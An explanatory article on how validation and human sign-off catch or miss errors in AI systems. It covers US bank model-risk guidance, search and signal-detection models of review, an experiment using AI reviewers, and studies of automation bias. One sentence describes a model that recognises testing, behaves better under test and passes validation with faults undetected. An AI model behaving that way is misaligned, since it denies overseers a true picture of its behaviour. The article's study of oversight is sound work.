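# How model validation and human sign-off catch or miss errors in AI systems

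## What validation and sign-off are meant to do

Model validation means testing whether a system performs as expected for its intended use, and where it fails. Sign-off is a named person's approval of a release, an output or an action before it goes ahead. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on both to find errors before they do harm. For example, a bank validates a credit-scoring model before using its scores to make lending decisions. A radiologist approves a report that software drafted, and an engineer approves a code change that a coding assistant wrote.

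Validation measures how a system performs across many cases, before anyone relies on it and again during use. For a system that extracts figures from documents, it can establish that 97 figures in 100 are right, and perhaps that most of the errors come from scanned documents, but not which figure in a particular output is wrong. A person who signs off on an output looks at that one output and can hold it back, but may see too few cases to notice that the same mistake occurs in every document from a foreign company. Someone also has to sign off on the system itself before it is put into use, ideally with the validation results available.

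### One brief, two reviewers

Suppose an investment firm uses an AI system to draft one-page briefs on companies. Each brief has about twenty figures, such as revenue, net income and debt, which the system takes from the company's filings with the securities regulator. Each brief comes with a form for the company's name, the date, the filings used and the reviewer's signature.

One reviewer confirms that every field on the form has an entry, then signs. Another compares each of the twenty figures in the brief with the filings. She notices that the net income labelled "full year" covers a single quarter, corrects the error, and signs. The firm's record shows a name, a date and the word "approved" for both reviewers, so nobody reading it later can tell which of them opened a filing.

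The first reviewer gave procedural approval, which means confirming that the required steps and documents are complete, without testing the system's behaviour. The second reviewer compared one output with what it should have been. Behavioural testing does this for a whole system by running it on chosen inputs. To do this, the firm would pick perhaps a hundred companies, including awkward ones (a changed financial year, a restated result, accounts in yen). A person would extract the right figures from their filings, and the firm would run the system on the same filings and count the differences.

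Procedural approval is useful because a reviewer who looks only at the form will still notice that it lists no filing, or that nobody ran a test the firm's policy requires. But it can mislead if someone treats the signature as evidence about the figures. The same confusion can arise in validation, because a validator can confirm that a system has a test report, a risk rating and a named owner without reading the report or running the system.

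### Counting what a review finds and misses

The following terms let us measure how the reviewers differ. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a review finds. An escaped error is one still present after review, and a false alarm is a correct output that a reviewer rejects or flags.

Suppose the system drafts fifty briefs in a month, and thirty of their thousand figures are wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent. The table gives invented results for each reviewer, as if each had handled all fifty briefs.

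| | Checks that the form is complete | Compares figures with filings |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures in the record | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong figures found | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% |
| Escaped errors | 30 | 6 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 |
| Time, at 2 or 40 minutes a brief | under 2 hours | about 33 hours |

The five false alarms might be figures that a company had later restated, so that the brief was right and the reviewer had opened an old filing. Even a skilled reviewer could miss the six escaped errors through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. When 97 figures in 100 are right, a reviewer sees long runs of correct figures and may stop looking closely. One countermeasure is judge-first review,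 in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Here the reviewer would read the net income off the filing and write it down before looking at the brief.

In practice the firm would not know about the six. Its log of corrections holds only the errors the reviewer found, so the firm cannot calculate a catch rate from the log alone. To do that, it needs either a second, more thorough check of the same briefs or planted errors, which are errors someone inserts on purpose to measure whether a reviewer or a test finds them.

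Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make tests of the system itself less reliable. The model may behave better under test than in use, and so could pass validation with its faults undetected.

### The US banking agencies' guidance

Bank supervisors have set out in some detail what validation should involve. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Bankers call this guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen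 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies to complex quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, such as credit-scoring models. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness concerns how the developers built the model. Validators assess and document the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests, and judge both the quality and the extent of that evidence. For a credit model, they might ask whether the borrowers in the data resemble current loan applicants. When a model's theoretical construction is impractical to evaluate, the agencies accept other methods, such as comparison with other models or measures of interpretability, which give some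 indication of what drives a model's outputs.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gave a group of borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, validators count how many of them defaulted. One form is back-testing, which the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes as a comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Outcomes analysis is the part of validation closest to behavioural testing. The reviewer of the brief can check it against the filing, but a person who signs off on a single credit score has no outcome to check it against, because a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a loan went bad.

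Monitoring continues after release because products, clients and market conditions change, and a model that was accurate at approval may no longer fit them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no such minimum and lets timing and frequency vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. The agencies generally expect validation before first use, but they accept that a bank may put a model into service earlier to meet an urgent business need. In that case they advise the bank to consider controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.

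### Effective challenge

Both versions of the guidance treat effective challenge as central. This means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls these qualities "incentives, competence, and influence" and explains why each matters. Reviewers need technical knowledge and modelling skill to carry out the analysis. They have stronger incentives to challenge a model when their work is separate from development and when pay and company culture support criticism. They also need explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior management, because without that influence a correct objection may not lead to any change.

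According to the 2011 text, business managers who use a model's results in their daily work can also be useful critics, particularly when a result affects them and they disagree with it. But they concentrate on the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay, and they are less likely to dispute a result that favours them. They may also conclude that a model carries little risk simply because its results have looked good for the bank. The reviewer of the briefs could be in the same position if her manager counts briefs delivered, since each error she finds would then take time without adding to her count.

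SR 26-2 states that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". There is good reason for this, since a separate validation department can approve models because their files are complete, while a colleague who works near the developer may find the flaw. Independence remains one of the conditions for effective challenge, so the statement does not allow developers to validate their own models. However, it gives less weight to organisational structure, which an examiner can easily check from a chart. Rigour is harder for outsiders to see, and SR 26-2 includes no measure of it, such as a catch rate, a count of false alarms or the cost of a review.

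The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter treated critical review by knowledgeable parties, and the actions a bank took on the issues they raised, as signs of quality. Those actions can be seen in a bank's files as, for example, a changed assumption, a restriction on use or a withdrawn model. But if a bank's validators have never changed a model, the bank may have excellent models or may lack effective challenge, and a reader can't tell which from the files alone. Under SR 26-2, when a bank uses internal audit to assess model risk management, the auditors generally evaluate whether it is rigorous and effective without repeating the validation. That audit would be a natural place to measure how many faults the validators find. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

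### Where the guidance stops

SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A footnote to the guidance still allows for action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets.

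The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes its own actions to carry out tasks, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A conventional machine-learning model that produces credit scores is still in scope, but the system that drafts the company briefs is not. The agencies leave the choice of controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management.

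Supervisors have since turned to the excluded systems. In October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the three agencies were asking banks how they monitor and approve AI agents' actions and whether humans remain involved in key decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements for banks.

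According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, examiners may consider whether the people who oversee a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in when it is put to uses with serious consequences. These criteria are close to the conditions for effective challenge, applied to the person who approves an output or an action. Steptoe also reports that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if its behaviour changes when a vendor modifies it or someone alters its prompts. A validation report on such a system can go out of date even if no one at the bank has changed the model.

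The framework also has its own sign-off. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and added in a footnote: "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." The word "edited" implies that somebody read the draft. But a reader cannot tell what that person checked it against or whether they found any errors, just as a reader of the brief cannot tell from its signature.

### What would count as evidence that a check works

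Signatures, complete files and a separate validation department are evidence that a check took place, and they may help to show compliance where a law requires human oversight. To show that the check finds errors, an organisation needs to measure the share of errors it catches, in a setting where someone knows, independently of the check, which outputs are wrong.

A catch rate alone can mislead. A reviewer who rejected every figure in the fifty briefs would catch all thirty errors but also raise 970 false alarms. An assessment should also count the reviewer's hours and the delay to correct work. A reviewer who rebuilds each brief from the filings may find nearly every error, but the firm then has little reason to use the AI. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate and the damage a missed error does.

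Validation can be measured the same way. A bank could give its validators a model with a known fault, such as a data set that leaves out borrowers who defaulted early. It could then record whether they found the fault, how many sound parts of the model they objected to and how many weeks they took.

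## What theory predicts about checking

A measured catch rate describes one reviewer on one set of outputs. To predict how the rate would change if she had less time, errors were rarer or a colleague checked after her, an organisation needs a model of how checking works. Simple models of search and judgement yield definite predictions, but each depends on assumptions that real reviews may not meet.

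### How long a reviewer should look

Suppose a draft contains one error, and the reviewer is as likely to come across it in one minute of looking as in the next. If finding it takes k minutes on average, her chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. With k = 5, a reviewer finds the error about 9.5 per cent of the time in thirty seconds, 63 per cent in five minutes, 86 per cent in ten and 95 per cent in fifteen. Each further five minutes of review catches 63 per cent of the errors still missed, so each adds less than the one before.

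*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, extends the formula to work out when she should stop, by comparing the time spent looking with the time it saves. In its main example, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, while an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later, often of someone else's time. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If the chance that the draft still holds an unfound error is p, the next minute of looking finds it with a probability of about p/5. That minute saves more time than it takes, on average, if p/5 × 590 is more than 1, which means p must be above 5/590, or 0.85 per cent.

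So checking costs more than it saves if fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts have an error. Above that rate, the reviewer should check for k × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes. The table applies this formula to a calibrated reviewer, who is right about the error rate, and to one who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value.

| Drafts with an error | Calibrated: minutes of checking | Calibrated: drafts sent out wrong | Over-trusting: minutes of checking | Over-trusting: drafts sent out wrong |
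|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 0 | 2% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 6.3 | 8.5% |

The calibrated reviewer ends up with the same share of wrong drafts after checking, whether 2 or 30 per cent were wrong to begin with. A more accurate AI system saves her time, but her finished work has no fewer errors until the system is so accurate that she stops checking. Making errors easier to find improves quality more. If a link from each figure to the right page of the filing cut k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the number of errors she misses would both halve, and at a 10 per cent error rate she would need about 8 minutes instead of 12.

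A reviewer who trusts the AI too much looks more productive. If she believes the error rate is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, she checks each draft for under a minute and saves about 12 minutes. But other people lose about 46 minutes a draft to the extra errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes a draft.

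### Reviewers who don't bear the cost

These results assume that the reviewer counts the 600 minutes as if they were her own. If she is accountable for only 60 of them, her threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10 per cent, and she has no reason to check a system that gets one draft in ten wrong.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. She weighs success, failure and effort differently from her employer. In the model, her best choice is almost always to delegate every such task or none. A very small difference in checking skill can therefore change how a worker uses AI, for example from verifying its output to passing it on unread. Some workers then serve their employer worse with AI than without it, even though they judge the AI's accuracy correctly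 and act sensibly given their own priorities. Huang and colleagues chose the values in their main example for illustration, so we can't infer from it how many workers are in this position.

A long queue has a similar effect. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose reviewing time is scarce, so every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. As the queue grows, each minute of review causes more total delay, and the risk at which a check is worthwhile rises in proportion. In one calculation, making riskier drafts more common raises this threshold from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. The reviewer would then pass a draft unchecked even if she thought it had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. This result comes from the queue alone, and any effect of fatigue over a long session would be additional. The numbers are again illustrative, and the model treats the team's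 attention as a single pool, though in practice the shortage may be of a few senior people.

### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the search model with AI reviewers instead of people. The drafts gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, taken from quarterly filings newer than the AI models' training data. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole draft. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 600, so a full check saved time on average once more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error.

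When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32 per cent of the planted errors, three caught 48 per cent and nine caught them all. The early lookups therefore caught more errors each than the later ones, as the search model assumes. In a second test the reviewer knew the true error rate and chose how much to check. It checked more when errors were more common, but in 96 per cent of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2 per cent and everything from 10 per cent up, without the gradual increase shown in the table.

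The third test concerned over-trust. Lijo told the reviewer model that 3 per cent of drafts had an error when the true figure was 30 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes a draft but lost 135. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from lookups it didn't make. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but made no lookups.

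The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust makes review faster and worse, at least for this reviewer. It is weak evidence about people, who are seldom told exactly how heavily each error counts and may not do the calculation even when they are. It also could not test whether the rate of escaped errors stays constant, because a full check of nine lines always found the error. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run but did not register them externally, and used Claude to help run the experiment and write the paper.

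### Where the search formula fails

The formula allows for only one error per draft. In the investment firm's briefs, 3 per cent of figures were wrong. If those errors fall at random, about 46 per cent of twenty-figure briefs contain at least one and about 12 per cent contain two or more. A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on a brief has about a 91 per cent chance of finding any particular error. If the brief has three errors that are equally hard to find, her chance of finding all three is only about 75 per cent, and she will do worse if she signs after correcting the first.

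Reviewers can't find some errors, however long they look. If a company misprinted a figure in its filing, a brief that repeats the figure will match the filing, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for such errors by setting a minimum error rate. If a fifth of the errors in our example are of this kind, 2 per cent of all drafts will stay wrong after any amount of checking, which is more than twice the 0.85 per cent that the simple formula predicts.

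*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment reviews in the US food-assistance programme and finds the same limit. The simulated AI could flag only certain errors. Halving or doubling the five minutes a person spent on each flag changed the cost of the review but not which errors anyone could correct. To correct errors the AI couldn't flag, a person had to do an ordinary check of a whole category, which the main simulation assumed would succeed half the time.

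How much a longer check catches also depends on the shape of the curve. Huang and colleagues also use a curve that rises more slowly with later effort, 1 − 1/(1 + V/k) in the notation used here. With k = 5, the two curves give almost the same result for a thirty-second check, 9.5 and 9.1 per cent, but after twelve minutes they give 91 and 71 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 15 minutes on the first curve and 95 minutes on the second. A firm that has measured only quick reviews therefore can't tell how much a thorough one would catch. A reviewer who compares each figure on the page in turn follows neither curve, because she finds errors at a steady pace until she finishes.

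Lijo tried other curves and found that the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. Over-trust still never made a review slower or more accurate, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it made the review both faster and less accurate. That part of the theory depends only on a reviewer checking less when she expects fewer errors.

### Rare errors

Reviewers often can't be sure whether an output is wrong, even when they check it. A net income figure, for example, may look a little low for a full year and still be right. Signal detection theory accounts for this uncertainty, unlike search models, which treat an error as obvious once the reviewer reaches it. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, though some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, written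 d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for correct ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an output.

A reviewer with d′ = 2 considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If half the outputs are wrong, her best threshold is midway between the averages for correct and wrong outputs. She then catches 84 per cent of the errors and rejects 16 per cent of the correct outputs. When wrong outputs are rarer, her best threshold rises, so she needs stronger evidence to reject an output. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives this shift as the logarithm of the odds that an output is correct, divided by d′. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the threshold rises by ln(99)/2, or 2.3 standard deviations, and she catches about 10 per cent of the errors.

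The new threshold is the best she can do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong. With the old threshold, she would catch 84 errors but reject about 1,570 correct outputs. With the new one, she catches 10 errors and rejects about 5 correct outputs. She makes about 95 mistakes in all, only slightly fewer than the 100 she would make by approving everything.

Few organisations would weigh the two mistakes equally. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a version of the formula that accounts for the consequences of each. If a miss wastes 600 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10, the reviewer should catch about 77 of the 100 errors and accept over 1,000 false alarms. A firm that wants a high catch rate for rare errors therefore has to make sure false alarms cause the reviewer little trouble. If her manager complains each time she holds back a correct brief, she has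 good reason to raise her threshold.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their observers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. A reviewer with d′ = 3 would also miss 7 per cent when half the displays contained a target, but if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula predicts that she would miss 51 per cent when 1 per cent did. The observers' miss rate rose as predicted, but by less. They may have thought a miss worse than a false alarm, or adjusted only partly to how rare the targets were.

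Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much more willing to answer that there was no target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift was larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. Most reviewers of AI outputs don't get such quick feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

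A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes records from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who often corrects figures from the wrong quarter could similarly miss the one brief that reports yen as dollars.

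A low catch rate can come from a high threshold or from low sensitivity, and each needs a different remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction for language models that oversee another AI's recommendations. A long record of the AI's steps might make errors harder to recognise, or it might make the overseer more willing to reject everything, which would raise false alarms as well as catches. Better sensitivity helps a lot when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, if misses and false alarms count equally, increasing sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 3 raises the catch rate at the best threshold from 10 to 49 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that sensitivity depends partly on whether the relevant cues reach the reviewer in time, so training will not help a reviewer who lacks access to the filing.

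### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, the second finds 60 per cent of the 40 per cent that the first missed, and together they catch 84 per cent. If the second finds only 30 per cent of what the first missed, the total falls to 72 per cent.

Shared blind spots can make the result worse than that. Suppose that a third of the errors cannot be detected from the filings alone, and that each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer catches 60 per cent of all errors, as before, but two together catch only 66 per cent, and adding more reviewers would not raise the total above 67 per cent.

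Some evidence on repeated misses comes from experiments in which the same person searched a display twice. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that when displays paired two different kinds of target, observers missed the same target both times in 12.8 per cent of them, where chance predicted 6.8 per cent. But in a plain search for a letter T among Ls, Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. Whether a second look helps thus seems to depend on why the first one failed. Two people may differ more than one person does from one look to the next, unless they share the same training and sources.

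Under the search formula, two independent reviewers do no better than one reviewer who takes twice as long. With k = 5, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors in 4.6 minutes and 84 per cent in 9.2 minutes. The case for a second reviewer therefore rests on her finding different errors, for instance because she knows the accounting rules or works from another source, and on her actually looking. A calibrated first review leaves 0.85 per cent of drafts wrong, and at that rate another check is no longer worthwhile, so a second reviewer who assumes that the first was careful has no reason to check. If the first one skimmed, nobody has checked the draft. Having two people search together may not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists it among seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent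 targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

An organisation can test whether its system is accurate enough to need no review by thoroughly auditing a random sample of drafts. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n drafts are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below q, that chance has to be 5 per cent or less, which requires about 3/q audits without an error. For Lijo's threshold of 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent, the exact number is 352. If one audited draft has an error, the total required rises to about 560.

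A system's true error rate has to be well below the threshold for it to pass reliably. At these costs, a system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent is good enough to leave unchecked, but it would get through 352 audits without an error only 17 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes the auditors miss nothing. If they catch 80 per cent of errors, the firm needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. The drafts have to be independent and typical of the work the system will do, and the firm has to restart the count if a vendor changes the model.

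Lijo's own drafting system shows how the rule works at a less demanding threshold. In the experiment, a full check was worthwhile at an error rate of 4.5 per cent, and showing that a system's rate is below that takes about 67 clean audits. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts an upper bound of 2.1 per cent on its error rate if the briefs count as independent. But they came from only 20 sets of filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 briefs on unrelated companies. In a separate comparison, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as Sonnet working alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the reviewer corrected nothing.

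## Experiments on why people miss AI errors

In theory, a reviewer might miss an error for several reasons. To find out which matter in practice, researchers give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and vary one feature of the task, such as the stated source of the advice or the work needed to correct it.

Some experiments find over-reliance, in which people accept wrong advice they could have rejected and so miss errors. Others find under-reliance, in which people discount good advice, raise false alarms, and do worse than if they had followed it.

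### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each one looked. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

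These differences probably overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair, and without a group that worked unaided we can't tell by how much. The three experience groups also averaged only nine people each. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies, while large randomised trials support the benefits of AI in tasks such as breast screening.

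*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice brought a tenfold gain, probably in the odds of a right decision. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

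More recent trials have used language models. Sánchez describes one in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Ignorance of what such models can get wrong is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomised whether the doctor saw the assistant's suggestions. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the suggestions and 62.3 per cent of those without.

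The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistake independently. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong first diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who didn't see it. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway, perhaps because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the assistant. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

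Training seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised experiment in which 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. More training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The size of this association is uncertain because the study had so few residents, and judging written cases is a different task from reading scans.

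### The label "AI"

A wrong suggestion can mislead people whatever its source, so *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of calling the source an AI. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers right or wrong. The score was too harsh for the version some teachers saw, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the version others saw, which had only one and deserved 2.

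Each teacher then graded the exercise, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one. The difference was 3 points if the teacher left the 5 in place and 0 if the teacher corrected it fully.

| Score shown | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
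| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues report a 22 per cent larger gap after adjusting for characteristics such as age, experience and subject. The unadjusted averages differ by 14 per cent.

The label had no detectable effect for the lenient score, but the interval is wide and includes an increase as large as the one for the harsh score. A combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error, so there is stronger evidence that the effect differs between the two conditions than that the label has no effect on lenient scores.

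Much of the error also remained whatever the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the score left, on average, 46 per cent of the harsh error and 64 per cent of the lenient one, even though they had the list of right and wrong answers in front of them. Some of this may have been deliberate, since teachers' comments mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to depart from a mechanical grade.

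One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings fit this only in part. They rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both conditions, though the gap was smaller when the score was harsh. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These shares come from separate calculations and overlap, so they can't be added. The teachers also answered the questions about ability and responsibility after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

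The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to conclude that teachers who are confident with technology make worse reviewers.

The list of right and wrong answers made the fair grade easy to work out, so the experiment measures willingness to overrule a score more than the ability to spot that it is wrong. A reviewer without such a list has to spot the wrong score as well as be willing to overrule it.

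### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitudes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a job much like the investment firm reviewer's. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in one year and one category, "according to the AI", and the worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. They scored the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

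Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type the correct one. The workers who had to type the correct figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so the extra work did not make them less accurate overall. They were right 68 per cent of the time in a simple comparison, against 66 per cent for the other group, and there was no reliable difference in a fuller statistical model.

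In signal detection terms, the typing requirement seems to have raised workers' threshold for rejecting a figure. It may also have made some workers check again and find that the AI was right. Either way, the requirement is a poor choice for a firm that considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who flags it.

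The first three tables tested the effect of first impressions. The AI was right in all three for half the workers and wrong in all three for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how the workers treated the next seven tables. Dratsch and colleagues also opened with a run of correct suggestions, but for every radiologist, so their experiment can't show whether the opening contributed to the later misses.

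Offering a bonus didn't make workers more accurate either. Half of them could earn £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical workers caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate, although they also raised more false alarms. Workers aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones, which is consistent with the age pattern among the Greek teachers. However, nobody can assign attitudes or ages at random, so other differences between the workers may explain these results.

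The kind of error affected how often workers caught it far more than the typing requirement did. Workers caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were on the screen. One figure was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. A more careful worker with the same knowledge might have done little better on these tables. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds checking right figures and 54 seconds checking wrong ones.

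### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

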